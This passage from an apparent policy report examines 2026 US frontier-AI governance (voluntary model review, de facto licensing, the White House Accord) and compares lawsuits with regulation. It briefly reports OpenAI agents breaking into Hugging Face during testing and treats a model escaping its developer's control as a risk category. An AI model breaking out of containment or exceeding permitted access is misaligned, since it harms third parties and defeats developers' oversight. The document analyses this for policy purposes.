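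No court or legislature had stopped the president, but he could not have created a mandatory licence by order alone. Just Security points out that he would have needed an existing or new statute, and that courts would otherwise have blocked the attempt. So the order mostly renounced a power he did not have, and his actual decision was not to ask Congress for it.

The block on regulation therefore constrained Trump only weakly, because he could still ask developers to submit their models for review. The Brennan Center (2026) sees the order as an attempt to reconcile the administration's opposition to regulation with its recognition that it could not ignore the security risks. A voluntary review serves that purpose well because officials can examine models and still say that they do not regulate them. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order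 had created the basis for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on 26 June, before the government had finished designing the review process. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and the government approved each company. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected to need official approval for each customer. In a memo to staff, quoted by The Decoder, Sam Altman wrote that approval would be "on a customer by customer basis". The company's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, said only that OpenAI had told the government about the partners' participation.

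Officials had some reason for caution. OpenAI called Sol, the strongest of the three versions, its most capable model yet for cybersecurity. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them reliably. It also conceded that such tests cannot cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

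The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The order had given Commerce only a consulting role, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was among the officials who dealt with Altman. Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" in which OpenAI made many changes, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the first partners received it.

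OpenAI said it had received permission from the government. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

### The unpublished framework

The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August, and the White House decided to keep it secret. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that outsiders did not know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

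Even the 30-day limit is unclear. AEI notes that the order does not specify calendar days or business days. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that it also does not specify when the period starts or what happens when it ends. She adds that roughly 100 organisations have early access to models, but nobody has published the criteria for choosing them. Early access matters commercially because a bank or software company that gets a powerful model weeks before its rivals can find and repair its own flaws first.

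Some of the secrecy is sensible. If the test questions leaked, a developer could train a model to do badly on them to avoid review. But the government can publish a threshold without publishing the test. De Mooy cites the encryption controls of the 1990s as a precedent, when the government published key lengths but kept its methods of assessment classified.

A public threshold could be based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The draft Great American AI Act and California's vetoed SB 1047 both used 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup>. A developer knows how much computation a model will take before training begins. But computation is a poor measure of danger, because more efficient methods produce the same abilities with less of it, and a little extra training afterwards can add new abilities. De Mooy would use a computation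 threshold only to decide which models to test more closely.

### Licensing in practice

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August, makes the fullest argument that this is a licensing system. Adam Conner, who wrote both this and the Lawfare article, concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together the steps let the president determine what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The export order against Anthropic is an implicit threat to any developer that declines to take part.

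Conner worries most about abuse. Under secret rules, he writes, the government could treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. It could also hold back one company's model while allowing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. He does not claim that either has happened. He also accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

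An analyst at another think tank shares his view. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the analyst recalls arguing, when Trump signed the order, that it really set up involuntary preapproval. The government had not yet restricted either company's models, which makes the prediction more impressive than a description after the fact.

The administration can answer that no law required OpenAI to wait for approval and that OpenAI itself called the arrangement voluntary. The company also had something to gain. It said a short delay was the best route to a wide release, and it wanted to help design a process it could reuse.

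OpenAI's consent is weak evidence that it had a free choice. The government had taken Anthropic's models off the market two weeks earlier, so OpenAI did not need an explicit threat to feel pressure to agree. Altman called the limited release of GPT-5.6 "bad news" and said the company had planned open access. However, no official is known to have threatened OpenAI, so a court applying the law on coercive requests might not find coercion.

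"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of what happened in June and July. It may not fit the finished framework, which could be milder or stricter than the improvised process that OpenAI went through. That process was worse for developers than a real licence in one respect. A licence gives its holder a right to proceed, and a company that is refused one can appeal. The White House denies giving the go-ahead that OpenAI received, so OpenAI would officially have had no decision to challenge if the answer had been no.

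### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's name for AI). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (named as SpaceX in the later commitments). Microsoft, which also develops advanced models, is not among them. The accord's four points cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding".

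The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to convene an independent board committee by then to review compliance.

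These promises concern how a company runs its laboratory, so they relate more closely to the failures behind the Hugging Face attack than a test of hacking ability does. But a company could easily keep them without changing much. The standards are internal, and a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor, who has no deadline to finish. The Illinois frontier law, by contrast, requires annual audits.

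The accord imposes no penalty on a signatory that misses a deadline, but the task force has threatened unspecified consequences. In October its leaders warned AI companies against late notification and inadequate fixes, adding that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of those leaders, Emil Michael, wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic and will now build the system through which laboratories report hacks and jailbreaks. The companies know that the government can use export controls and contracts against them, but they cannot know which failures would lead it to do so, or whether it would treat a favoured company the same way.

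State law may do more to enforce the accord than any federal measure. A company that falsely announced it had hired an auditor could face a deception claim like the one California has brought against OpenAI. Such a claim would not cover a company that openly missed the deadline, because it would not have deceived anyone.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and did not discuss any new laws or rules. The meeting began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House has been considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation.

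### What a lawful licence would need

A mandatory licence would need a clearly worded act of Congress. The Supreme Court is reluctant to read an old or vague statute as giving an agency power over a major industry, and it rejected the Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate cigarettes under the drug law. The act would have to specify which agency decides, which models need a licence, and what the agency may do about a model released without one.

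The First Amendment could impose further conditions. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether model weights are speech but advises Congress to include protections for speech anyway. In the main precedent, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's film licensing system because an exhibitor who was refused a licence had to start a court case himself, with no assurance of a quick ruling. The Court held that a censor must, within a short fixed period, either approve a film or go to court, where the censor must prove that the law allows a ban. The judges applied this test to encryption licences in the withdrawn 1999 opinion for Daniel Bernstein.

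The film cases put the burden of proof on the government, whereas safety licensing usually puts it on the company. A drug maker, for example, has to show that its medicine is safe and works. For a model that might help attackers shut down a power grid, putting the burden on the company is safer, because officials may be unable to prove a danger that no one has seen yet. But if courts treat releasing a model as speech, Congress may have to accept the burden falling on the government. That would be riskiest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and no agency can recall. Thorlin (2026) finds in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Court's rulings leave only a narrow path to regulating these models.

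Standards would have to let a developer predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the model will need a licence and what the developer must show to get one. They would also have to change quickly as models improve. Ordinary federal rulemaking, with its public comment period, can take a year or more, so Congress might let the agency update technical thresholds faster and hear objections afterwards.

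De Mooy proposes a maximum review period, after which a developer may release the model by default. American drug law already has such a rule for clinical trials, which a company may begin 30 days after applying unless the agency orders a hold. The default protects developers from an agency that never answers, but it is dangerous if the agency has too few experts to finish in time. A licensing law without money for testers could therefore let through the models that are hardest to assess.

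A developer refused a licence would need written reasons and a right to go to court. Some of the evidence would be classified, but judges already read such material in private in other national security cases, and the agency could give the company a summary.

Conner suggests that Congress should perhaps also be able to override a restriction. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress can do this only by passing a law, which the president who imposed the restriction could veto. The original act would constrain a president more if it made any restriction lapse after a few months unless Congress extended it.

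## Do governments switch tools when regulation is blocked? The cases compared

Trump used a voluntary review of AI models instead of a licensing law, but he never asked Congress for such a law, so the review is weak evidence that governments switch tools when regulation is blocked. Some of the other cases are better evidence. The table compares all nine, using the best-documented episode where a case had several.

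| Case | What was blocked, and how | Who acted, and with what | How long after | Block given as the reason? | What became of it | Substitution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco, 1994–1998 | Federal safety rules, by exemptions Congress wrote up to 1976 | State attorneys general: lawsuits | 18 years | By one private lawyer in the suits | $206 billion settlement with advertising limits; a statute in 2009 | Partly |
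| Encryption: the 2016 iPhone order | A duty to unlock devices, by opposition in Congress | FBI and Justice Department: a court order | Four months after deciding not to seek a law | An earlier private email points that way | Government withdrew | Yes |
| Platforms: design suits, from 2023 | Claims over users' posts, by Section 230; some feature rules, by the First Amendment | State attorneys general: consumer and nuisance suits | 27 years after Section 230 | New Mexico gave it for the form of its suit | $17 billion settlement; New Mexico order facing appeal | Partly |
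| Platforms: pressure over posts, 2021 | Bans on lawful speech, by the First Amendment | White House and agencies: requests and threats | No meaningful interval | No | Platforms removed some posts; no ruling on legality | No |
| State AI laws, 2025 | A federal bar on them, by Congress | White House: lawsuits and funding limits | Five months after the Senate vote | In part: the order was to apply until Congress set a national standard | States still enforce their laws | Partly |
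| OpenAI, 2026 | Florida's chatbot bill, by the state House; California's stronger safety bill, by a veto | Attorneys general: a criminal investigation and nuisance suits | Under a month in Florida; two years in California | No | No charges; both suits pending | Partly |
| Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 | Nothing | Defense secretary: supply chain risk designations | – | No | Courts split; Pentagon changing suppliers | No |
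| Export order on Anthropic, June 2026 | A recall, because no statute provides for one | Commerce Department: an is-informed letter | Ten days after the White House disclaimed licensing | No | Lifted after 18 days in return for promises | Partly |
| Review of new models, from June 2026 | A licence, which the president chose not to seek | White House: voluntary review | The same day | No | Limited one release for 13 days; rules still secret | No |

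One case supports substitution, five support it partly and three do not. These judgments depend mostly on officials' aims and motives, because the order of events rules out very little. The tobacco exemptions, Section 230 and the First Amendment are so old that anything officials did was bound to come after them. A short gap between the block and the response is better evidence, as in the iPhone case, but Florida's gap was even shorter, and its attorney general was reacting to alarming chat logs.

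The substitute tool often has the same aim as the blocked regulation. California got Meta to hide "like" counts after a court had blocked the state's rule on them, and the export order achieved a recall that no agency had the power to require. Other cases are clear mismatches. Florida's failed bill would have required parental consent, but its criminal investigation concerned an adult planning a shooting. The tobacco payments replaced a tax that any state legislature was free to pass.

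Few of the officials who acted said they were making up for a missing rule. The best evidence of motive comes from small episodes, such as California's second case against Backpage's managers and Sheriff Dart's letters to the card companies. In both, as in the FBI's iPhone case, an office had a particular target, could not reach it one way and tried another.

This table cannot show how often a block leads to a switch, because officials used another tool in all nine cases. Blocks that did not lead to a switch are easy to miss. For example, Virginia, North Carolina and Kentucky were under the same federal exemptions as Mississippi but never sued the cigarette companies. Measuring the rate would require a list of blocked rules compiled by someone who didn't know what happened next, and nobody has made one. Two broader studies approach the question differently.

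### When Congress relies on private lawsuits

Congress can leave the enforcement of a law to an agency, or it can encourage private people to sue, for example by making a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's lawyers or pay several times the actual loss. Farhang (2008), in *Public Regulation and Private Lawsuits in the American Separation of Powers System*, modelled Congress's choices from 1887 to 2004 and found that conflict with the president over control of the agencies makes it rely more on private suits. Legislators who expect a hostile president to enforce a law weakly can leave enforcement to private plaintiffs, who do not answer to the president. An article on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy describes the motive as insulating enforcement from an executive controlled by another party.

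The resulting system is very large. In *Litigation and Reform*, Farhang (2011) counted more than 1.6 million lawsuits enforcing federal laws over the previous decade, in fields from antitrust to environmental law. Private parties brought about 97% of them. Conflict between the branches has also become more common. According to Farhang (2021), different parties controlled Congress and the presidency 20% of the time from 1900 to Nixon's election in 1968, and 69% from Nixon through Trump's first term.

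Those two percentages are weak evidence by themselves, since the civil rights and environmental movements also changed American law around 1970. A statistical model can adjust for such changes only to the extent that researchers have measured them. Still, Farhang's evidence that lawmakers bypass an institution they cannot control is the strongest available, because it covers more than a century and many subjects.

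Farhang's work supports a different claim from the substitution hypothesis. In these cases Congress was able to regulate. It wrote the rules and chose who would enforce them, usually before any agency had failed to enforce them. In most of the AI disputes, there was no federal rule to enforce. Farhang's theory suggests that if a Congress of one party writes an AI law under a president of the other, the law will give people harmed by AI a right to sue.

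### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers rules on general-purpose AI, the broad class of models that includes ChatGPT and Claude, in 19 countries and the European Union. The countries range from Kenya to Japan, and none of the 20 jurisdictions hosts a developer of frontier models. The researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills for prohibitions and for duties to assess large risks, test models and report serious incidents.

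Schwab and colleagues found 101 relevant documents containing 382 provisions, only 22% of which are binding law. Twenty-five of the documents, with 97 of the provisions, govern a single field such as finance, elections or online safety. Of the 144 public bodies the documents name, 113 existed before they had any work on AI, and only nine are dedicated AI regulators. They conclude that jurisdictions without a general AI statute govern AI through regimes built for other purposes. In Britain, for example, all twelve binding provisions are in two statutes, one on online safety and one on crime and policing.

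The pattern of substitution is weaker than the totals suggest. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions account for all 25 single-field documents. The seven with no binding law on these models should need substitutes most, yet Israel is the only one of them with any single-field documents. South Korea has a general AI statute but still leaves serious-incident reporting to voluntary guidelines from its financial supervisor.

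The counts also cannot show cause. The data describe a single date, 30 July 2026, so they don't show whether a general law failed before officials turned to an older one, or whether a government ever wanted a new statute. A Canadian expert told the researchers that Canada prefers to regulate by sector because its priority is commercialising AI, so its approach is a choice rather than a response to blocked legislation. The sample is not random, and it leaves out the United States, military rules and companies' voluntary promises. Schwab and colleagues present their account of borrowed institutions as a hypothesis.

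The counts miss a possible substitute in Chile. The country's AI bill has been before the legislature since 2024, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. The mapping records nothing else there. But according to one expert, companies at first resisted a recommendation from the national consumer agency, and chatbots on Chilean shopping sites then began to identify themselves as AI. The recommendation may be a substitute for part of the stalled bill, or the agency may have issued it anyway.

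The study also weakens the idea that substitutes are usually crude. Fifteen of the 21 provisions on financial services come from bodies that can enforce them, although none is in a statute. A bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect questions at the next inspection. The supervisor knows the industry and states its expectations in advance, which was not true of the export order against Anthropic. But older regimes cover only the harms they were designed for. An AI failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment may not have to be reported.

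### The Paris investigation of X and Grok

Paris prosecutors have spent almost two years on a criminal investigation of the social network X and, since November 2025, of its chatbot Grok, even though the European Union has both an AI Act and a platform law, the Digital Services Act. This counts against the idea that prosecution substitutes for regulation, because prosecutors should then have less to do where regulators have strong powers.

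The case began with X's algorithm. The Paris prosecution office said it received two reports on 12 January 2025, from a member of parliament and a senior official, alleging that the algorithm was serving foreign interference (Parquet de Paris, 2025). The office formally opened an investigation that July. Prosecutors added Grok after it wrote posts in French questioning the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz, and widened the case again in January 2026 after X users had Grok undress real people in photographs (Hendrix, 2026, *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*). At least 23,000 of the resulting images showed child sexual abuse, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*.

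Police searched X's Paris offices in February. X's owner, Elon Musk, did not appear for questioning on 20 April, and investigating judges took over the case in May, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, X's former chief executive and three companies under formal investigation. The suspected offences include complicity in distributing child abuse images, spreading sexual deepfakes and denying crimes against humanity (Parquet de Paris, 2026). In late August, the head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, in a book described in Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026). Musk calls the case politically motivated, and X denies wrongdoing.

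Civil enforcement was available throughout. The European Commission had been investigating X under the Digital Services Act since December 2023. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026). On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened a second case, on whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

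Defenders of the substitution hypothesis could argue that France itself was blocked. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* notes that once the Commission opens a case, national authorities lose their own Digital Services Act powers over the same suspected breaches. But Paris prosecutors never had those powers, and they took up the Grok images more than three weeks before the Commission opened its case. Defenders could also argue that European regulation was too slow or not fully in force. The first fine took two years, and the AI Act's fines for developers of general-purpose models did not yet apply in January 2026. This argument is better, but it changes the hypothesis, because almost any prosecution can count as a substitute if slow regulation counts as blocked.

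A simpler explanation is that the two authorities were doing different jobs. The Commission checks whether a company manages risks properly, while prosecutors investigate whether somebody committed a crime. France would punish the distribution of child abuse images whatever its rules for platforms. Yet the prosecutors also say they want to bring platforms into compliance with French law, and in February they invited X's managers to explain how they planned to comply. They were using a criminal case partly to regulate X, although the Commission was already doing so.

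So this kind of prosecution can happen even where regulation isn't blocked, and some of the American cases might have happened under full regulation too. But one investigation cannot show that blocks have no effect, because American prosecutors might still turn to criminal law more often than French ones. A proper test would compare how often prosecutors in each country do so, allowing for France's broader speech crimes.

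So far, X has made more documented changes in response to the fine than to the criminal case. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's measures to correct the breaches that led to the fine (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). X is still asking a European court to annul the decision, with the US Justice Department's support (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). X announced limits on Grok's editing of photographs of real people on 14 January, before the police search and the Commission's second case, so those limits were probably mostly a response to public anger. European lawmakers also responded with a civil ban on AI tools that undress people, which took effect in early December 2026, although Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or better enforcement of existing ones.

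### Who acts, when, and with which tool

The phrase "governments switch tools" is misleading for about half of the cases that fit the hypothesis. In the tobacco, Meta and OpenAI cases, an attorney general stepped in after a legislature, a governor or a court had stopped someone else. Attorneys general act independently and may share the aim of a failed bill without having worked for it, which is one reason they so rarely give its failure as their motive. Passing the missing law would therefore not necessarily end the lawsuits.

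Incidents explain the timing of government action much better than blocked regulation does. The states began investigating Instagram weeks after a former employee's leak, and 25 years after Section 230 became law. Officials acted days, weeks or a few months after the San Bernardino attack, the break-in at Hugging Face and Amazon's jailbreak. Florida opened its criminal investigation a year after the university shooting, once prosecutors had reviewed the accused student's conversations with ChatGPT. Tobacco is the main exception. Smoking had been killing people for decades, and governments acted after lawyers found a new kind of plaintiff.

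The form of the block has a clearer effect on the choice of tool, and it can be checked against the text of the law without guessing at motives. Section 230 left room for federal charges against Backpage's managers and for state suits over Meta's own features. The First Amendment restrains the government but not a private company's moderation, so officials asked companies to remove content that the government could not ban. California's frontier law provides only for fines, and the state's attorney general used nuisance law to seek a court order. The Commerce Department had power over exports but not over unsafe products, so it responded to a worry about hacking with a rule based on nationality.

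The people who write a ban on regulation therefore influence which tools governments use instead, mainly through the exceptions they allow. For example, the 2025 House bill exempted criminal penalties, which would have given a legislature that still wanted to regulate AI developers good reason to pass a criminal law.

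## Which substitutes suit frontier AI risks

When a ban on regulation takes away some of officials' tools, it also limits which dangers they can deal with. Frontier AI models pose at least four dangers. An attacker could use a model to break into computers or make a pathogen. A model could escape its developer's control during internal testing. A thief could copy a model's weights and run it without safeguards. A chatbot can harm its users gradually, for example by reinforcing a delusion over months of conversation.

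| Risk | Action before harm | Information from inside the company | Coverage of every developer | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber or biological attack | Essential for attacks that could kill many people | Useful, though outsiders can test a released model | Essential, because attackers can choose the least guarded model | Hours or days after someone finds a serious weakness |
| Loss of control in testing | Essential | Essential, because outsiders do not see the tests | Essential, because any developer's model could escape | Hours during an escape |
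| Theft of weights | Essential, because nobody can recall a copy | Essential, because security is hard to judge from outside | Needed for every model worth stealing | Hours during a break-in |
| Gradual harm to users | Desirable, but later correction still helps | Useful, because internal research can reveal a pattern | Less urgent | Months |

### When lawsuits can do the work of regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) sets out economists' standard way to compare lawsuits with rules as means of controlling accidents. Liability makes whoever causes harm pay the victims afterwards, while regulation has a public authority set precautions in advance. The choice between them depends on whether the authority or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs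 to run.

Developers know far more about their models than officials do. This favours liability, because a company that expects to pay for accidents can use that knowledge to prevent them. It is less clear whether liability is cheaper to run than regulation. Lawsuits cost money only after somebody gets hurt, while a regulator needs staff every year. But Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that each dollar a victim receives through the courts costs another dollar or more in legal and other expenses.

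Two problems with lawsuits favour regulation: a disaster could cost more than any developer owns, and victims may not know whom to sue. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved.

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell put the argument into a formula. A company chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise

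*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, which falls as spending, *x*, rises, and *q* is the chance that victims sue. The last term is the smaller of the harm, *h*, and the company's assets, *y*, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Society would do best if the company minimised *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h* instead. The company therefore spends too little if victims might not sue or if the harm exceeds its assets.

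Suppose a developer could spend $2 billion a year on containing its models, and that this would cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion a year, so society would gain $5 billion by spending $2 billion. But if the developer has $100 billion in assets, it could pay no more than that in damages, and its expected liability would fall only from $1 billion to $0.5 billion. A company that cared only about money would therefore not spend the $2 billion.

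If a lawsuit were certain, the precaution would pay for itself once the developer had more than $400 billion to lose. Florida's complaint values OpenAI at more than $850 billion, which would make the saving $4.25 billion. But victims can't collect a company's market value, and much of it would disappear after a disaster. Even with the full $850 billion at stake, the company would skip the precaution if it thought the chance of having to pay was below about 47%.

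Liability works much better for small, frequent harms. Suppose an AI agent sends 50,000 payments a year to the wrong accounts, at a loss of $10,000 each. The total is $500 million, which a large developer can pay. A $100 million repair that halved the errors would save $250 million in damages, so the company would make the repair without a regulator's order.

That assumes every victim recovers the loss. If only one in five did, fixing the fault would save the company only $50 million, and it would leave the fault alone. Shavell shows that courts can correct for this by raising damages in proportion, here to five times the harm. Penalties that a state collects for each violation can have a similar effect. Raising damages would not help in the trillion-dollar case, because the company could not pay even the original sum.

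Real companies are less narrowly selfish than the one in the formula, because their staff may care about the victims and their managers may fear disgrace. In the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks it would be just as unwise to assume that AI developers are much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products.

### Six tools against four risks

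In the ratings below, a "good" tool could be the main control on a risk, a "partial" tool could remove some of the danger, and a "weak" tool would remove little of it.

| | Cyber or biological attack | Loss of control in testing | Theft of weights | Gradual harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Partial | Weak | Partial | Weak |
| Damages and civil penalties | Weak | Partial | Weak | Good |
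| Nuisance orders | Weak | Partial | Weak | Partial |
| Purchasing | Weak | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Export control | Partial | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Informal pressure | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak |

Export controls and informal pressure can quickly limit access to a model that could be used in attacks. The Commerce Department's order took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline within hours, and the voluntary review kept GPT-5.6 from the general public for 13 days. But an attacker who loses one model can turn to another, including open models from Chinese developers that neither measure can withdraw. Criminal law can deter and punish ordinary hackers, but it is much less useful against the developer, who will rarely have intended the attack.

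Ramakrishnan points out that liability for damages can even give a developer a reason to publish a model's weights, although doing so increases the danger of misuse. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs, which may show that an attacker used it. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run a private copy, and victims may be unable to prove which model the attacker used.

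Of these substitutes, nuisance orders are best suited to failures in testing, but each binds only one developer, and California's request for one is still awaiting judgment. Purchasing conditions could cover several developers at once if agencies asked for proof of containment. Informal pressure leaves a developer free to return to its old practices. Export controls fit poorly because a dangerous test may not involve a foreigner.

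A developer can be liable for damages when a test goes wrong, although usually not under product liability law, which covers harm from products that a company has sold or distributed. A model under test has not left the company. Ordinary negligence law, the general duty to take reasonable care, has no such limit. In 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues described a hypothetical case in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm and the worm escapes from the test. They thought the developer might be liable for careless containment. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two years later, the damage was small enough for OpenAI to pay, but a lawsuit after a much larger escape would come too late.

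Negligence law may also require a developer to guard its model weights. In 2008 Florida's highest court recognised that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to protect it from a thief who might use it to kill. Ramakrishnan cites the case as a precedent for AI. But a stolen model might do damage years later in another country, where nobody could trace it to the theft. Prosecutors can charge an employee who sells the weights, but they are unlikely to catch a foreign intelligence officer who steals them.

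Export controls do little to prevent theft because they depend on people applying for licences. A government can do more as a customer, because it can inspect a supplier's security, as the Pentagon did when it vetted Anthropic. Officials can also privately warn a company about a plot they have learned of through secret intelligence.

Lawsuits are suited to gradual harm to users because the victims usually know which product they used, the company can pay, and a late remedy still protects later users. They can also reveal what happened inside the company. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

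Such families may struggle to find an expert who can say what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a chatbot behaves in a plainly unacceptable way, such as by encouraging suicide, a jury should be allowed to infer carelessness from the behaviour itself. The family would still have to show that the chatbot contributed to the death, which can be hard if the user was already ill.

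### The case for relying on general law

Some economists and lawyers think AI needs few rules of its own. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* argues that laws should target harmful outcomes, whatever tool caused them. Courts can already hear claims for negligence, defective products, deception, fraud and discrimination. They have tested these laws for decades, and a plaintiff has to show a real injury, whereas people who draft rules for a new technology have to guess what will go wrong.

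Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, applies the same reasoning to hiring. An applicant rejected because of his race suffers the same harm whether the cause was a biased manager, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm. A special law for algorithms might lead employers to keep the biased manager, even though software is easier to test and correct. Lyons prefers Utah's approach, under which using AI is no defence for breaking consumer law.

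Cost is another objection, as it was in the debate over state AI laws. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a study in which regulatory burdens acted like a 2.5% tax on profits and reduced innovation across the economy by 5.4%. The center recommends a pause like the one in 2004, when Congress restricted new safety regulations for commercial spaceflight so that the industry could develop first.

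Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, adds that lawsuits can work even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Legislators have to roughly agree on the size of a risk before deciding how much precaution to require, while courts can wait until someone is harmed. Companies that must pay for harm also have a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of, whereas companies that only have to follow rules can stop once they comply.

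But Weil does not think existing law is enough. If a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable business and it secretly steals strangers' identities, the victims may be unable to name any precaution the developer should have taken. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill that would make the developer pay if a human who did the same thing would be liable and neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model could have foreseen what the agent did.

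These arguments are persuasive for discrimination, fraud and much of the harm to chatbot users. Courts know how to value such injuries, and a mistake in one case can lead to better conduct in the next. A strict rule written too early could easily do more damage than the problem it addresses.

These substitutes are much weaker when the harm is irreversible. People can learn from accidents only if they survive them and can repair the damage. A court cannot undo the release of a pathogen, and Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* observes that nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. The comparison with spaceflight fails for a similar reason, since a rocket accident mostly harms people aboard or nearby, while an AI-assisted epidemic could reach every continent.

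Supporters of general law partly concede this. The International Center for Law & Economics says that existential risks are matters for Congress, not the states. That division of labour is reasonable, but Congress has not yet acted, and a pause on state rules would not make it act.

In a 2024 newspaper article, the law professor Ramakrishnan argued that safety regulation might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared, and that accident law was a better starting point. Two years later, Ramakrishnan still preferred negligence to other forms of liability but also wanted rules set in advance, because those abilities were emerging.

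Ramakrishnan also argues that lawsuits discourage companies from looking for danger or disclosing it, because a record of an alarming test result can expose a developer to punitive damages on top of compensation. This happens in other industries too, but society depends unusually heavily on AI developers to discover what their products can do. Ramakrishnan therefore calls reliance on lawsuits alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

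The prospect of bankruptcy can also make a company more reckless. A developer that has caused an enormous accident may expect the court's ruling to bankrupt it. Before the ruling, it might release a powerful new model in the hope of earning enough to survive, because another accident could not make its owners much poorer.

### Strict liability and insurance as repairs

One proposed fix is strict liability, which would hold developers liable even if they had been careful. A model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would apply it to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The harm would have to include at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.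 A developer that published its model's weights would also be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by copies during the next five years.

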